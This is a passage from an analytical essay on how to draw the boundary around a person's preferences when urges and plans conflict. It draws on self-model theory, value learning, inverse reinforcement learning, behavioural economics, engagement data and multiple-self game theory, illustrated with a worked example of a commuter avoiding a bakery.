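Frankfurt relies on people's attitudes to their own desires. Steven Byrnes, in his series *Intuitive Self-Models* (2024), tries to explain where those attitudes come from. *Practically-A-Book Review*, a review of the series, introduces his idea with examples from vision. People watching a screen may see an object rotate when the pixels are only changing colour, and some images can flip between two interpretations. Byrnes thinks that people's perceptions of their own thoughts and desires are also models, which can be useful without being accurate in every respect.

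According to Byrnes's *The Active Self*, this self-model includes an inner source of decisions, the Active Self. People feel that the Active Self wants something when they find the thought of themselves having or doing it attractive, which is different from finding the thing itself attractive. For example, the smell of a doughnut may make eating one appealing to Mara, even though she dislikes the thought of being someone who eats doughnuts every morning. She will then experience the craving as an urge that acts on her. If she liked that thought, she would experience the same craving as her own desire.

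In discussing the series, Byrnes adds that people have an innate drive to be liked and admired by those they like, and that this drive causes many of the desires they regard as their own. If Mara moved to an office where everyone admired a hearty appetite, her craving might come to feel like part of her, even though it would be just as strong as before and the same smell would cause it.

Byrnes makes the stronger claim that the Active Self corresponds to nothing real, just as no life force lies behind people's sense that living things are animated. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, the last post in the series, he argues that such ideas are the wrong way to understand urges, willpower and self-control. If he is right, Mara's feeling that the craving is foreign is good evidence of how she sees herself, but not of a real division in her mind.

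This makes Frankfurt's test harder to trust where shame is involved, but it doesn't refute the test, which needs only attitudes and not an inner self that holds them. A man raised to despise homosexuality may experience his attraction to other men as an alien urge and sincerely want not to be moved by it. Few people today would conclude that the attraction isn't his, and he may stop seeing it as alien after he moves somewhere more tolerant.

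### Acting first and finding the purpose later

People's view of themselves may also change what they want. *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (tsvibt, 2022) argues that a person acquires many of her values in three steps. First, she acts, for any mix of reasons. She then interprets her past actions as those of a coherent agent with a goal, although no such goal produced them. Finally, she adopts the goal, and it guides what she does next. For example, a boy might join a climbing club because his friend did. A year later, he might notice that he has spent every weekend climbing, conclude that he loves mountains, and choose a university near them.

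The pursuit of money for its own sake might fit the proposal. Someone who began by earning money to pay for other things may look back, see a person who was always after money, and make money her goal. In the discussion of the essay, tsvibt admits that there are probably many other explanations. The proposal would lose support if imitation explained people's values better, for example if people adopted the values of those around them even under pressure to behave differently.

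Some experiments show a smaller effect of the same general kind. Simon and colleagues (2008) describe studies in which people rated features of job offers, such as the salary or the commute, before choosing between the offers. When they rated the features again, at around the time they decided, they saw the good features of the offer they favoured as better and its bad features as less bad. The reverse happened for the offer they rejected. *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* (Lee and Holyoak, 2021) reports five experiments in which choosing between snacks also shifted people's judgements of them, including how pleasant and nutritious they were.

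These studies show that making a choice can bring someone's evaluations into line with it, for example by slightly raising their opinion of a salary on the day they decide. They don't establish the much bigger claim that people acquire lasting goals in this way.

If the proposal is even partly right, though, Mara's judgement can help set the boundary as well as report it. If she looks back at her evenings and concludes that she takes care of her health, she might become more careful. She might instead look back at her mornings, decide that she can't resist doughnuts, and stop bothering with route B. The same record supports both conclusions, and whichever she adopts may become truer because she adopted it.

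### Asking people how they want to be modelled

If nothing outside a person settles how to divide her, perhaps her own preferences about the matter should. Charlie Steiner develops this idea in *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts about AI systems that learn what people want. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good guide once someone tries to maximise it.) Steiner used his thermostat argument to deny that people have one true set of wants, so he proposes that the system consider many models of a person, look for those that explain a lot for their size, and choose and combine them partly by how the person wants to be modelled.

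What Steiner calls meta-preferences include which of our desires we endorse and how we want to resolve conflicts between them. When he says he likes dancing, he has in mind a model that divides the day into activities, whereas his liking for the taste of sugar belongs to a model made up of brief sensations. He clearly wouldn't want a system to conclude that he should give up dancing and stay at home eating sugar, and this is evidence about how the system should combine the two models. He also doesn't want it to use the most detailed model possible, because that model might imply that whatever he does is what he wanted to do.

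He also favours caution when models disagree. Suppose nine models of someone's taste in food rate a strange meal at 2 out of 10, while a tenth rates it at 1,000. The average is about 102, so a system that maximised the average would serve the strange meal over a familiar dinner that all ten models rate at 8. Steiner would give more weight to the pessimistic models, which favours the familiar dinner. The same caution could apply to boundaries. Telling Mara about a quick route with no bakery would look helpful on more ways of dividing her than confiscating her purse, which would look helpful on only a few.

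Stuart Armstrong's *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019) also gives meta-preferences a central role. Having argued with Mindermann that behaviour can't reveal what someone wants, Armstrong turns to the models people use in their own thinking. If a man imagines arriving late and imagines arriving wet, and judges that being late would be worse, Armstrong counts this as a partial preference. The agenda is to collect many of these and combine them into a single utility function, letting the person's meta-preferences guide the process and using default rules where they run out. Treating such judgements as preferences is a normative assumption, which Armstrong makes openly. (Some economists make a related attempt to "purify" preferences of mistakes.)

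### Who answers for Mara?

To use Mara's meta-preferences, an observer first has to find them. They might be in what she says on a Sunday evening, in what she says at the counter, or in a diary she kept last year. No separate part of her does the introspecting, so the observer has to decide which processes count as Mara considering how she wants to be modelled. That decision requires at least a rough boundary before her answer can help to draw one.

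Steiner accepts that the result can depend on where the process starts, and thinks that some dependence is unavoidable. A system has to begin by treating humans, and not evolution, say, as the thing whose values it should learn. How much the start matters depends on how the system updates. Suppose it gives the evening planner a weight of w and the morning self a weight of 1 − w, then asks each how much weight the planner should have. The planner answers 0.9 and the morning self answers 0.2. If the system averages their answers using the current weights, the new weight is

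0.9 × w + 0.2 × (1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7 × w.

Repeating this always leads to a weight of about 0.67 for the planner, wherever the system starts. But if the system lets whichever self has more weight decide, the planner ends up with 0.9 if she starts above a half and 0.2 if she starts below it. And if each self demands all the weight, averaging leaves the weights unchanged. So the result always depends on the updating rule and sometimes also on the starting point. Asking Mara which rule to use raises the same question about which self is answering.

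Mara's stated view favours the evening planner, but this may partly be because the planner does most of the talking. People usually discuss how they want to live when they are calm and have time to think, and a craving that only responds to a smell can't state a view at all. What she says therefore mostly reflects the planner's side of the conflict.

There are better reasons to give the planner's judgement more weight in deciding how to help Mara. The craving takes nothing into account, but the planner can consider the pleasure of a doughnut and revise her view when she learns something new. These reasons assume that a view formed by considering more is more truly a person's own. Many people would accept that assumption, but evidence about Mara's brain or behaviour cannot establish it.

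An observer can at least find out how much depends on that assumption by asking Mara the same question at different times. If she says while holding the doughnut at the counter that she wishes someone had stopped her, it hardly matters which moment the observer trusts. If she says instead that she was being silly last night and that a doughnut is one of the pleasures of her day, the observer has to choose between her two answers.

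## How does the boundary change the preferences inferred from behaviour?

Mara's evening choices suggest that she wants to avoid doughnuts, while her purchases at the counter suggest that she wants them. An observer can turn each record into a number, given a rule that links choices to values. The exponential rule behind MacDermott and colleagues' measure is a common choice, and for two options it gives:

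odds of x over y = exp(value of x − value of y).

When one option is better by 1, she picks it about 2.7 times as often as the other. Suppose route B and walking past the bakery without buying anything are each worth 0, and the time saved by route A is worth 0.2.

### What is a doughnut worth to Mara?

At the counter, Mara buys a doughnut 8 times in 10. The odds are 4 to 1, so the doughnut is worth ln 4, or 1.39. If the boundary encloses all of Mara, this is how much she wants one, and she should look forward to it the evening before. Route A then offers her the saved time and an 80 per cent chance of a doughnut:

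value of route A = 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.31.

The odds in favour of route A are now 3.7 to 1, so she should pick it on 79 per cent of evenings, but she picks it on 30 per cent. The observer can make the model fit by adding a separate dislike of route A. Her actual odds of 3 to 7 correspond to a value of ln(3/7) = −0.85, so the dislike must be worth 1.31 + 0.85 = 2.16. That is more than ten times the value of the time she saves, and although she may hate the traffic, nothing else she does suggests this.

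If only the evening planner is the agent, the 80 per cent chance of buying is a fact about her surroundings. The value of a doughnut to her, d, then has to satisfy

0.2 + 0.8 × d = −0.85,

which gives −1.31. (It is a coincidence that this is the same size as the value of route A above.) Her purchases tell the observer how strong the craving is, but not what she wants.

An observer who models Mara as two agents can keep a separate value of a doughnut for each, 1.39 for the morning self and −1.31 for the planner. But deciding whether the doughnut is good for Mara overall requires weighting the two agents, and her choices don't determine those weights. With equal weights, the doughnut is worth 0.04 overall. If the planner's weight is above about 0.51, the overall value is negative.

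| Agent | Value of a doughnut | What else the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| All of Mara | +1.39 | A dislike of route A worth 2.16 |
| The evening planner | −1.31 | A craving that wins 8 times in 10 |
| The planner and the morning self | −1.31 and +1.39 | A weight for each |

Even the comparison between the two agents assumes that they are equally noisy. If the planner's choices were only half as sensitive to differences in value, we would infer from the same evenings that the doughnut's value was −2.37, and the doughnut would count as a harm whenever her weight was above 0.37.

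More observation can rule out some of these models. Suppose the bakery closed for a month. If Mara disliked route A itself, she would pick it on only 12 per cent of evenings. The planner would pick it on 55 per cent, because only the small time saving would matter. But if Mara did pick route A that often, the observer could say that she disliked walking past an open bakery, with its queue on the pavement. The whole-person model would then fit again, but only with another special assumption.

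### Is the randomness a mistake?

Economists and machine learning researchers both use the exponential rule. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two fields, which separately developed much the same mathematics. They also ask why a person's choices look random if she maximises a reward function, since she should nearly always have one best action in each situation.

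Economists explain the randomness by saying that Mara knows something the observer doesn't. On this view, she walks past the counter on 2 mornings in 10 because she doesn't want a doughnut on those mornings. Since she buys only when she wants one, reaching the counter is worth more to her than an 80 per cent chance of an average doughnut. Its value is ln(e^1.39 + 1) = 1.61, and the whole-person model now predicts route A on 86 per cent of evenings, which is even further from the truth. The result therefore also depends on whether the modeller treats the randomness as error or as unseen preference.

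For many purposes, the choice of boundary matters little. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Most travellers presumably don't choose their routes to avoid temptation, so treating the whole traveller as the agent does little harm. But such a model might infer from Mara's detours around the bakery that she likes longer walks.

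### Inferring beliefs and biases along with preferences

The value of −1.31 inferred for the planner also depends on what she expects to happen at the counter. If she thought she would buy a doughnut only half the time, the value inferred from the same evenings would be −2.09. If she were sure she would walk past, doughnuts would be irrelevant to her choice of route, and no value she placed on them could explain it. The observer therefore has to infer her beliefs and her preferences together.

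Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that does this. In their example, a person walks around a grid looking for lunch. She prefers the vegetarian café to the doughnut shop, but the doughnut shop becomes more tempting as she gets closer. The model divides the value of each meal into an immediate and a delayed part, and discounts the delayed part steeply at first. A naive walker doesn't foresee the temptation, so she takes the short route to the café, which passes the doughnut shop, and goes into the doughnut shop instead. A sophisticated walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it, as Mara does.

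The observer starts with a range of possible people, who differ in their preferences, beliefs, discounting, noise and foresight. After watching some walks, the observer assigns more probability to the people who would probably have taken those walks.

In one test, the walker ate at the doughnut shop twice and took the long way to the café once. A model without present bias implies that she prefers doughnuts and that the café visit was noise. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because the detour makes sense only if she was avoiding temptation.

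Fifty people then judged the same walks, and 27 of them said that she preferred the café. Such a narrow majority is weak evidence that most people's reasoning matches the model, but it suggests that many people don't simply equate what someone chooses most often with what she wants.

Other judges had to explain a single walk without knowing what the walker believed. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more than temptation, and the model also ranked temptation lower. For example, the walker might have passed a nearer doughnut shop because she didn't know it was open. Similarly, an observer who had seen only one of Mara's evenings might reasonably guess that she took the detour because she thought route A was closed.

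Present bias lets the observer keep all of Mara inside the boundary without inventing a dislike of route A. Suppose a doughnut brings an immediate pleasure and a later harm. At the counter, she multiplies only the harm by β, the number that marks down whatever isn't immediate. In the evening, she multiplies both by β. Several versions fit her behaviour exactly:

| β | Pleasure | Harm | Pleasure minus harm |
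|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 8.0 | −2.6 |
| 0.8 | 13.5 | 15.1 | −1.6 |

With β at 0.5, for example, the doughnut is worth 5.4 − 0.5 × 8.0 = 1.4 at the counter and 0.5 × (5.4 − 8.0) = −1.3 in the evening. Her choices don't determine β, so the size of the harm is uncertain. In both versions the doughnut is bad for her on balance, but this follows from treating the extra weight on the present as a bias. Someone who thought people underrate future pleasures could treat the evening judgement as the mistake.

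Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show why it is hard to say what such a person should do. Joining a gym has a value of −1, exercising has a value of −16, and the benefits have a value of 30. Each comes one step after the last, and the person divides the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t. Before joining, she values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. Once she has joined, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home without exercising.

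Whether the best policy includes exercising depends on which moment's preferences the observer trusts. Skalse and Abate define several ways such an agent could act, and prove that in general its behaviour isn't enough to identify the best policy. They also cite a proof that only exponential discounting, where value falls by the same proportion at each time step, avoids these preference reversals.

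### Learning the bias from data

An observer who assumes the wrong bias can badly misjudge a person's preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The natural explanation is that he underestimated the work. An observer who assumes present bias might conclude that he enjoys writing at night, and a machine trying to help him might delete the draft so that he can enjoy writing it again.

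Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias instead. They simulated people moving around a grid, some with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. They trained a neural network to imitate how these people planned, then worked backwards from the network to the rewards. Because Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone can't separate planner from reward, Shah and colleagues added assumptions. They assumed that each simulated person planned in the same way on similar tasks, and either that the observer knew the rewards for some tasks or that the person was close to optimal.

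To test each method, they planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned:

| Method | Average share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect choices | 67.0 per cent |
| Assume choices that are right apart from noise | 79.7 per cent |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 per cent |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4 per cent |
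| Learn both together without that start | 2.6 per cent |

The last row shows how much the results depended on the assumption of near-optimal choice. Without it, the network could not distinguish someone seeking a reward from someone avoiding it.

The neural network also plans only approximately, which lowers its performance. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, the learned planners earned about 87 per cent, compared with 98.1 per cent for an exact planning method. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. That seems too pessimistic in general, because the exact method earned only 8.7 per cent when the person was unbiased but noisy. However, all of these people were simulated, and nobody could check a real person's inferred rewards this way.

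Mara would violate the assumption that people plan the same way on similar tasks, unless the observer counts the evening and the counter as different kinds of task. To learn a separate planner for the counter, the observer would need to know what she wants in some decisions she makes during a craving, but what she wants then is what is in dispute.

### How much does a small error matter?

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct preferences. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that a model which assumes perfect choices has no tolerance for error. A model that uses the exponential rule is safer, because it still identifies the best policy as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often.

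This guarantee covers many kinds of carelessness, but not temptation. If a doughnut is bad for Mara and she usually takes one at the counter, her most frequent action is the wrong one. The guarantee therefore fails for the people whose boundary is most in doubt.

Errors about the world are more troublesome. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove that even the tiniest mistake about the discount rate, or about what a person's actions lead to, can leave the inferred rewards at least 0.5 from the true ones. The scale runs from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, the greatest possible distance. In 2022, they had presumed that a small mistake of either kind would produce a similar ranking of policies. A mistake about how noisy the person is, by contrast, leaves the ranking unchanged.

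Mara's choice of route shows how a tiny mistake could do so much damage. Suppose the observer allows any value for both outcomes on route A. Buying a doughnut could be worth 1,000 and walking past without one −4,005. If she has an 80 per cent chance of buying, these values nearly cancel when weighted by their probabilities, and they explain her evenings as well as −1.31 and 0 do. But if the true chance is 81 per cent, the same values make route A worth about 49, and she should take it every day.

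An observer can prevent this by fixing the value of walking past at 0. The same error of one percentage point then changes the doughnut's inferred value only from −1.31 to −1.29. Skalse and Abate likewise say that restricting the possible rewards might avoid their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed. Their theorems describe the worst case rather than the typical error.

Moving the boundary is a much larger change than one percentage point. Route A leads to a doughnut with a fixed probability if the craving is outside the boundary, but to a counter where Mara can do as she likes if it is inside. Observers who disagree about the boundary therefore disagree about what her actions lead to, and the method needs this input to be correct.

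Some evidence suggests that better models help in practice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the person led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and less wrong models led to smaller ones. A person's biases can also be informative. Mara's detours give a rough measure of how much she wants to avoid doughnuts, which we couldn't infer from her route if she were never tempted.

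Recent papers model people in more detail. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) accounts for how attention can distort someone's plans. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's policy stays fixed. Dropping it would matter in Mara's first month at work, when she might take route A only because she hasn't yet learned how the bakery affects her.

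*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) deals with training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers. Earlier methods gave less weight to every rating made in a situation that tends to produce bias, including ratings the bias didn't affect. The new method adjusts the assumed rationality for each piece of feedback. Similarly, an observer could distrust Mara's doughnut purchases but still learn from the coffee she orders at the same counter. The observer would first have to decide which of the two the craving affects, and whether its influence is a distortion.

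### Is there a rational agent inside?

Economists have a similar dispute about how to judge what is good for people whose choices conflict. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to avoid assuming hidden preferences. They count x as better for a person than y only if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions. The conditions include anything that might affect her choice without changing the options, such as the time of day or the order of a menu.

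This ranking never contains cycles, but it can leave many pairs of options unranked. If Mara would always refuse a doughnut when choosing the evening before and always take one at the counter, the ranking doesn't show whether having the doughnut is better for her than going without. It does place a fresh doughnut above a stale one, as long as she never picks the stale one in either condition.

To fill some of the gaps, Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to discard choices that a person makes under a misapprehension. They mention American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that these visitors want to be run over. If the observer discards what Mara does at the counter, the observer will infer the planner's preferences. But Mara isn't confused at the counter, because she knows she is buying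 a doughnut and remembers what she decided the night before.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden make a more basic objection in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would choose if they reasoned correctly, and treat this as what those people really want. Infante and colleagues argue that this "preference purification" implicitly assumes a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts how those preferences are expressed in action.

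They object that nobody has shown that such an agent exists, and that good reasoning doesn't require one. Mara could know all the relevant facts, make no errors of logic, and still want a doughnut more when she can smell it. Being rational doesn't determine how much a smell should matter to her. If we removed every mistake in her reasoning, she might still have one preference in the evening and another in the morning.

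Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct preferences without believing in an inner agent. They can treat the choices a person makes with more information or fewer distractions as better evidence of what is good for her. This is convincing for a man with a nut allergy who orders a cake without knowing that it contains almonds. We can say that he would have chosen differently if he had known, without supposing that he has a wiser inner agent.

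The reply is less helpful when there is no false belief to correct. An economist could still say that a doughnut is bad for Mara because it harms her health, but this is a judgement about what is good for her, and it would hold even if no part of her objected to eating it. If the economist says that she really wants to avoid doughnuts, Infante and colleagues can ask why the evening planner's wants count as her real ones. Drawing the boundary around the planner is one way of assuming an inner rational agent, though an observer can do it openly as a choice about whom to help.

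### What people click on and what they say they want

Online platforms face this problem. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a user with an impulsive part and a reflective part. After each item in a feed, the impulsive part may make her continue to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective part decides whether to continue.

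Suppose that after each item, Ada's impulsive part has a 9 in 10 chance of making her read the next one, and otherwise her reflective part stops. Ben has no such impulse, but 9 times in 10 he judges that the next item will be worth reading. Both read an average of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 items per visit, and the platform's records of their visits look the same. If an item takes time worth 1, and a worthwhile item is worth 1.5, Ben gains 5 from an average visit. If only Ada's first item was worthwhile, she loses 8.5.

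A platform that measures success by time spent would treat Ada and Ben as equally satisfied. If it made the feed more tempting, Ada would read more and lose more. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that her reflective part might then stop her from opening the app at all, which is the equivalent of taking route B. Whether people come back may therefore be better evidence of what they value than how long they stay.

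*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, compared clicks with stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers collected tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for 806 users, along with the latest tweets from the accounts those users followed. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting which ones people would respond to. The researchers then asked the users about both sets.

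Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent of the latest political tweets. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they didn't prefer its political tweets. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted to see, the tweets expressed less anger and hostility, but users may also have seen less from people they disagreed with.

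So engagement was a fair guide to what these users said they wanted in general, but a poor one for politics. The study doesn't show that their answers were closer to what they really wanted. Someone might tell a researcher that she dislikes angry tweets because she would like to be a person who dislikes them. But an observer who infers preferences only from clicks has already favoured the impulsive part of the person, probably without meaning to.

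Training AI systems on people's immediate reactions carries the same risk. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) gives the example of someone with an addiction who would ideally like to be free of it. In the moment, he may approve of an answer that encourages the habit and dislike one that discourages it, so a system that learns from his approval could make the addiction worse.

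### Comparing the models with one another

If no fact about Mara makes one of these models the true one, the observer could stop looking for the true model, as Steiner recommends in *Goodhart*, the last post in *Reducing Goodhart*. The usual worry about AI systems that learn human values is that they will pursue a slightly wrong version of our true values until the two diverge widely. Steiner denies that we have one true set of values, so he thinks we can only compare reasonable models of a person with each other.

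The models of Mara agree about some things. Suppose a friend tells her about route C, which is as quick as A but has no bakery. Route C is worth 0.2. At present, her evening choice is worth −0.85 on 3 evenings in 10 and 0 on the rest, an average of −0.25. This is true in the planner model and also in the whole-person model, provided that her extra dislike applies only to route A. The friend could instead have a doughnut delivered to her desk:

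| Model | Gain from always taking route C | Gain from one delivered doughnut |
|---|---|---|
| All of Mara | +0.45 | +1.39 |
| The evening planner | +0.45 | −1.31 |

Averaging the models would slightly favour delivering the doughnut over doing nothing, but Steiner advises caution when the models disagree, which counts against delivering it. He would keep Mara in situations where the models roughly agree, which he treats as the domain of validity of her preferences. He thinks she would not miss a much better outcome elsewhere, because the idea that she has definite preferences breaks down outside those situations.

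Bernheim and Rangel's ranking is similarly cautious, since it counts one option as better only when no condition leads the person to choose the other. Both approaches depend on which models or conditions they include. Armstrong and Mindermann's model of a perverse Mara, who hates everything she does, also predicts Mara's behaviour perfectly. If it were included, the models would agree on almost nothing. Steiner's preference for models that explain a lot for their size won't exclude it, so the observer needs a normative assumption to leave it out.

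Comparing models that describe the world in different terms is also technically difficult. The two models of Mara both assign a number to a doughnut, but a model of her moods and a model of her monthly spending may have no outcomes in common. Steiner lists this as an unsolved problem, along with finding the agent-like models of a person inside a large general model of the world.

Steiner's advice works best when doing nothing is safe and familiar. One reader objected that every option may be unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people will want AI systems to invent new things. Suppose Mara's doctor offers her a treatment that would permanently remove her cravings. The planner would gain, while a Mara who simply likes doughnuts would lose a pleasure. Refusing the treatment would keep her life as it is, but the models also differ on whether that is good for her, so the observer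 still has to decide how much weight to give each model.

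## How does the boundary change what game theory predicts about people?

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose. They begin with a list of players and a payoff for each player from every possible result. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only her own. The theory doesn't determine who belongs on the list, so a player can be a firm, a person, or a person on a particular evening.

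In a 1953 paper that shaped the standard description of games that unfold in steps, Harold Kuhn imagined a player as a group of agents, one for each point at which the player might have to choose. Reinhard Selten made this precise in 1975 with his agent normal form, in which each agent chooses independently but receives the same payoff as the player. Splitting a player up in this way can change what game theory predicts, even though the agents all want the same thing.

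### One player or two?

Suppose a woman hides a spare key in the morning, forgets where she put it, and has time to look in only one place when she comes home in the rain. The porch is more convenient than the shed, and her payoffs are:

| | Looks in the porch | Looks in the shed |
|---|---|---|
| Hides it in the porch | 2 | 0 |
| Hides it in the shed | 0 | 1 |

If she is one player who plans the whole day, she will choose the porch both times and get 2. If her morning and evening selves are separate agents, choosing the porch both times is an equilibrium, but so is choosing the shed both times. As long as the evening agent will look in the shed, the morning agent does best to hide the key there, and vice versa. Both agents would do better if they both switched to the porch, but neither gains by switching alone. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems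 with Imperfect Recall*, use a game of this kind to show that treating one person as several agents can allow a plan that she would never choose as a single agent.

The two readings differ here because she forgets. If she remembered where the key was, she would look there in the evening, so in the morning she would choose the porch. Piccione and Rubinstein explain that the two readings give the same results when a lone decision-maker remembers everything, wants the same things throughout, and would respond sensibly at every point.

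Even for someone with a perfect memory, the possibility of mistakes can make it matter whether we model him as one player or as several agents. Suppose a man can take £1 now, or wait an hour and then choose between £1 and nothing. If he is one player, waiting and then taking the money is as good a plan as any. If he is two agents, the earlier one should take the money now, because he gains nothing by waiting and loses £1 if the later one chooses nothing by mistake. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, therefore exclude both plans that are never better and sometimes worse than another plan for the whole player, and choices that are never better and sometimes worse than another choice for one of the player's agents.

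### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a driver in a bar plans his way home. The second motorway exit leads home and is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0, and if he misses both he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

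If the driver can't randomise, his best plan is to drive past every exit, which gets him a payoff of 1. But when he reaches an exit, he can reason that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving the motorway is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. He now wants to abandon his plan, even though his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit.

Allowing him to use chance doesn't remove the conflict. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

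4 × p × (1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest when p is 2/3. He should therefore leave with probability 1/3, for an expected payoff of 1.33. On this plan, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so on reaching an exit he might give a probability of 0.6 to its being the first. If he could now choose a new probability for the rest of the trip, he would leave with probability 2/3. The only probability he would not want to change on reaching an exit is 5/9, which is worth just 1.19 when he is planning at the bar.

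Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the driver faces different considerations in the bar and on the road, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. One way to defend the original plan is to suppose that he controls only what he does at the exit in front of him. He treats the driver at the other exit as a separate agent who will leave with probability 1/3 whatever he does now. The two options are then worth

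leave: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

drive on: 0.6 × (4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the modified multiself approach and prove that every optimal plan passes its test. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) use the same approach to adapt standard kinds of equilibrium to games in which players forget.

However, the defence depends on how he forms his beliefs. He could instead split each possible trip's probability equally among the exits he would reach on it. This gives the first exit a probability of 2/3, which makes driving on worth 1.67 and leaving worth 1.33, so the plan fails again. Piccione and Rubinstein think this method is also reasonable, but they show that in a similar game it would lead someone to accept a series of bets that loses money on average.

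A more basic dispute is whether the driver may treat his choice at the other exit as fixed. The forum entry *Absent-Minded Driver Dilemma* compares his position with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of what someone will choose. Nobody predicts the driver's choice, but his two decisions are correlated because the same forgetful man makes both. If he finds an argument for leaving persuasive at one exit, he will presumably find it persuasive at the other. However, he makes the two choices at different times, and nothing forces the later one to match the earlier one. Piccione and Rubinstein find both views appealing but neither universally valid.

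Someone who loses count while eating from a bowl in front of the television may do better by putting the bowl away more or less at random than by always stopping or never stopping. Whether she keeps to that rule depends on whether she sees each handful as a separate decision.

### Mara's walk as a game

Mara remembers which route she took, but what she wants changes overnight. We can model her walk as a game in which eating a doughnut gives her a payoff of 4 immediately and −6 later, and taking route B gives her −1. At any moment, she counts later payoffs at half their value. These payoffs are assumptions, not inferred from how often she buys doughnuts.

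At the counter, the doughnut is worth 4 − 6/2 = 1 to her, so she buys it. The evening before, both the pleasure and the harm are still to come, so the same doughnut is worth (4 − 6)/2 = −1. Route B is worth −0.5 that evening, and taking route A without buying anything is worth 0. What she does then depends on whether she has present bias and whether she foresees it:

| Mara | What she expects at the counter | Route | Result |
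|---|---|---|---|
| Has no present bias | To walk past, correctly | A | Buys nothing |
| Has present bias but doesn't foresee it | To walk past, wrongly | A | Buys a doughnut |
| Has present bias and foresees it | To buy | B | Never reaches the counter |

Without present bias, Mara values the doughnut at 4 − 6 = −2 even at the counter, so she can safely take the quicker route. When she foresees a lapse, she compares −1 for route A with −0.5 for route B, so she takes B. An observer who saw only her route might conclude that the Mara who takes B has worse self-control than the one who takes A and buys a doughnut, although both would behave the same way at the counter.

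In this game, the prediction is the same whether the evening planner faces a second player or just a craving that reacts to a smell. Either way, she expects a purchase on route A and takes route B. The predictions differ once the morning self can respond to her plan. Suppose Mara always follows the route she picked in the evening unless it would make her late. A strategic morning self could stay in bed until only route A was quick enough. It would lose 0.5 by missing breakfast and gain 1 at the counter, for a total of 0.5, compared with −1 for walking the long way. A planner who expected this would put the alarm clock across the room. If the craving is only a shard, choosing route B is enough, and we shouldn't expect the planner and the craving to keep inventing moves against each other.

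### Planners, doers and earlier selves

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) describes two options for someone who foresees that she will abandon her plans. She can precommit, by making it impossible to change her mind or attaching a penalty to doing so. Otherwise, she can choose the best of the plans she will actually carry out. Mara does this when she chooses the detour, because she would prefer to take route A and buy nothing but knows she wouldn't do it. If she could precommit by leaving her purse at home, and this made the next day worse by 0.4, she would value that commitment at −0.2 in the evening and prefer it to the detour.

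People reverse their plans about risk as well as their plans about pleasure. Shefrin (2025) includes cases in which someone decides today which risks to accept tomorrow, then changes her mind as events unfold. For example, a gambler who plans to go home after losing £50 may want to keep playing once he has lost it.

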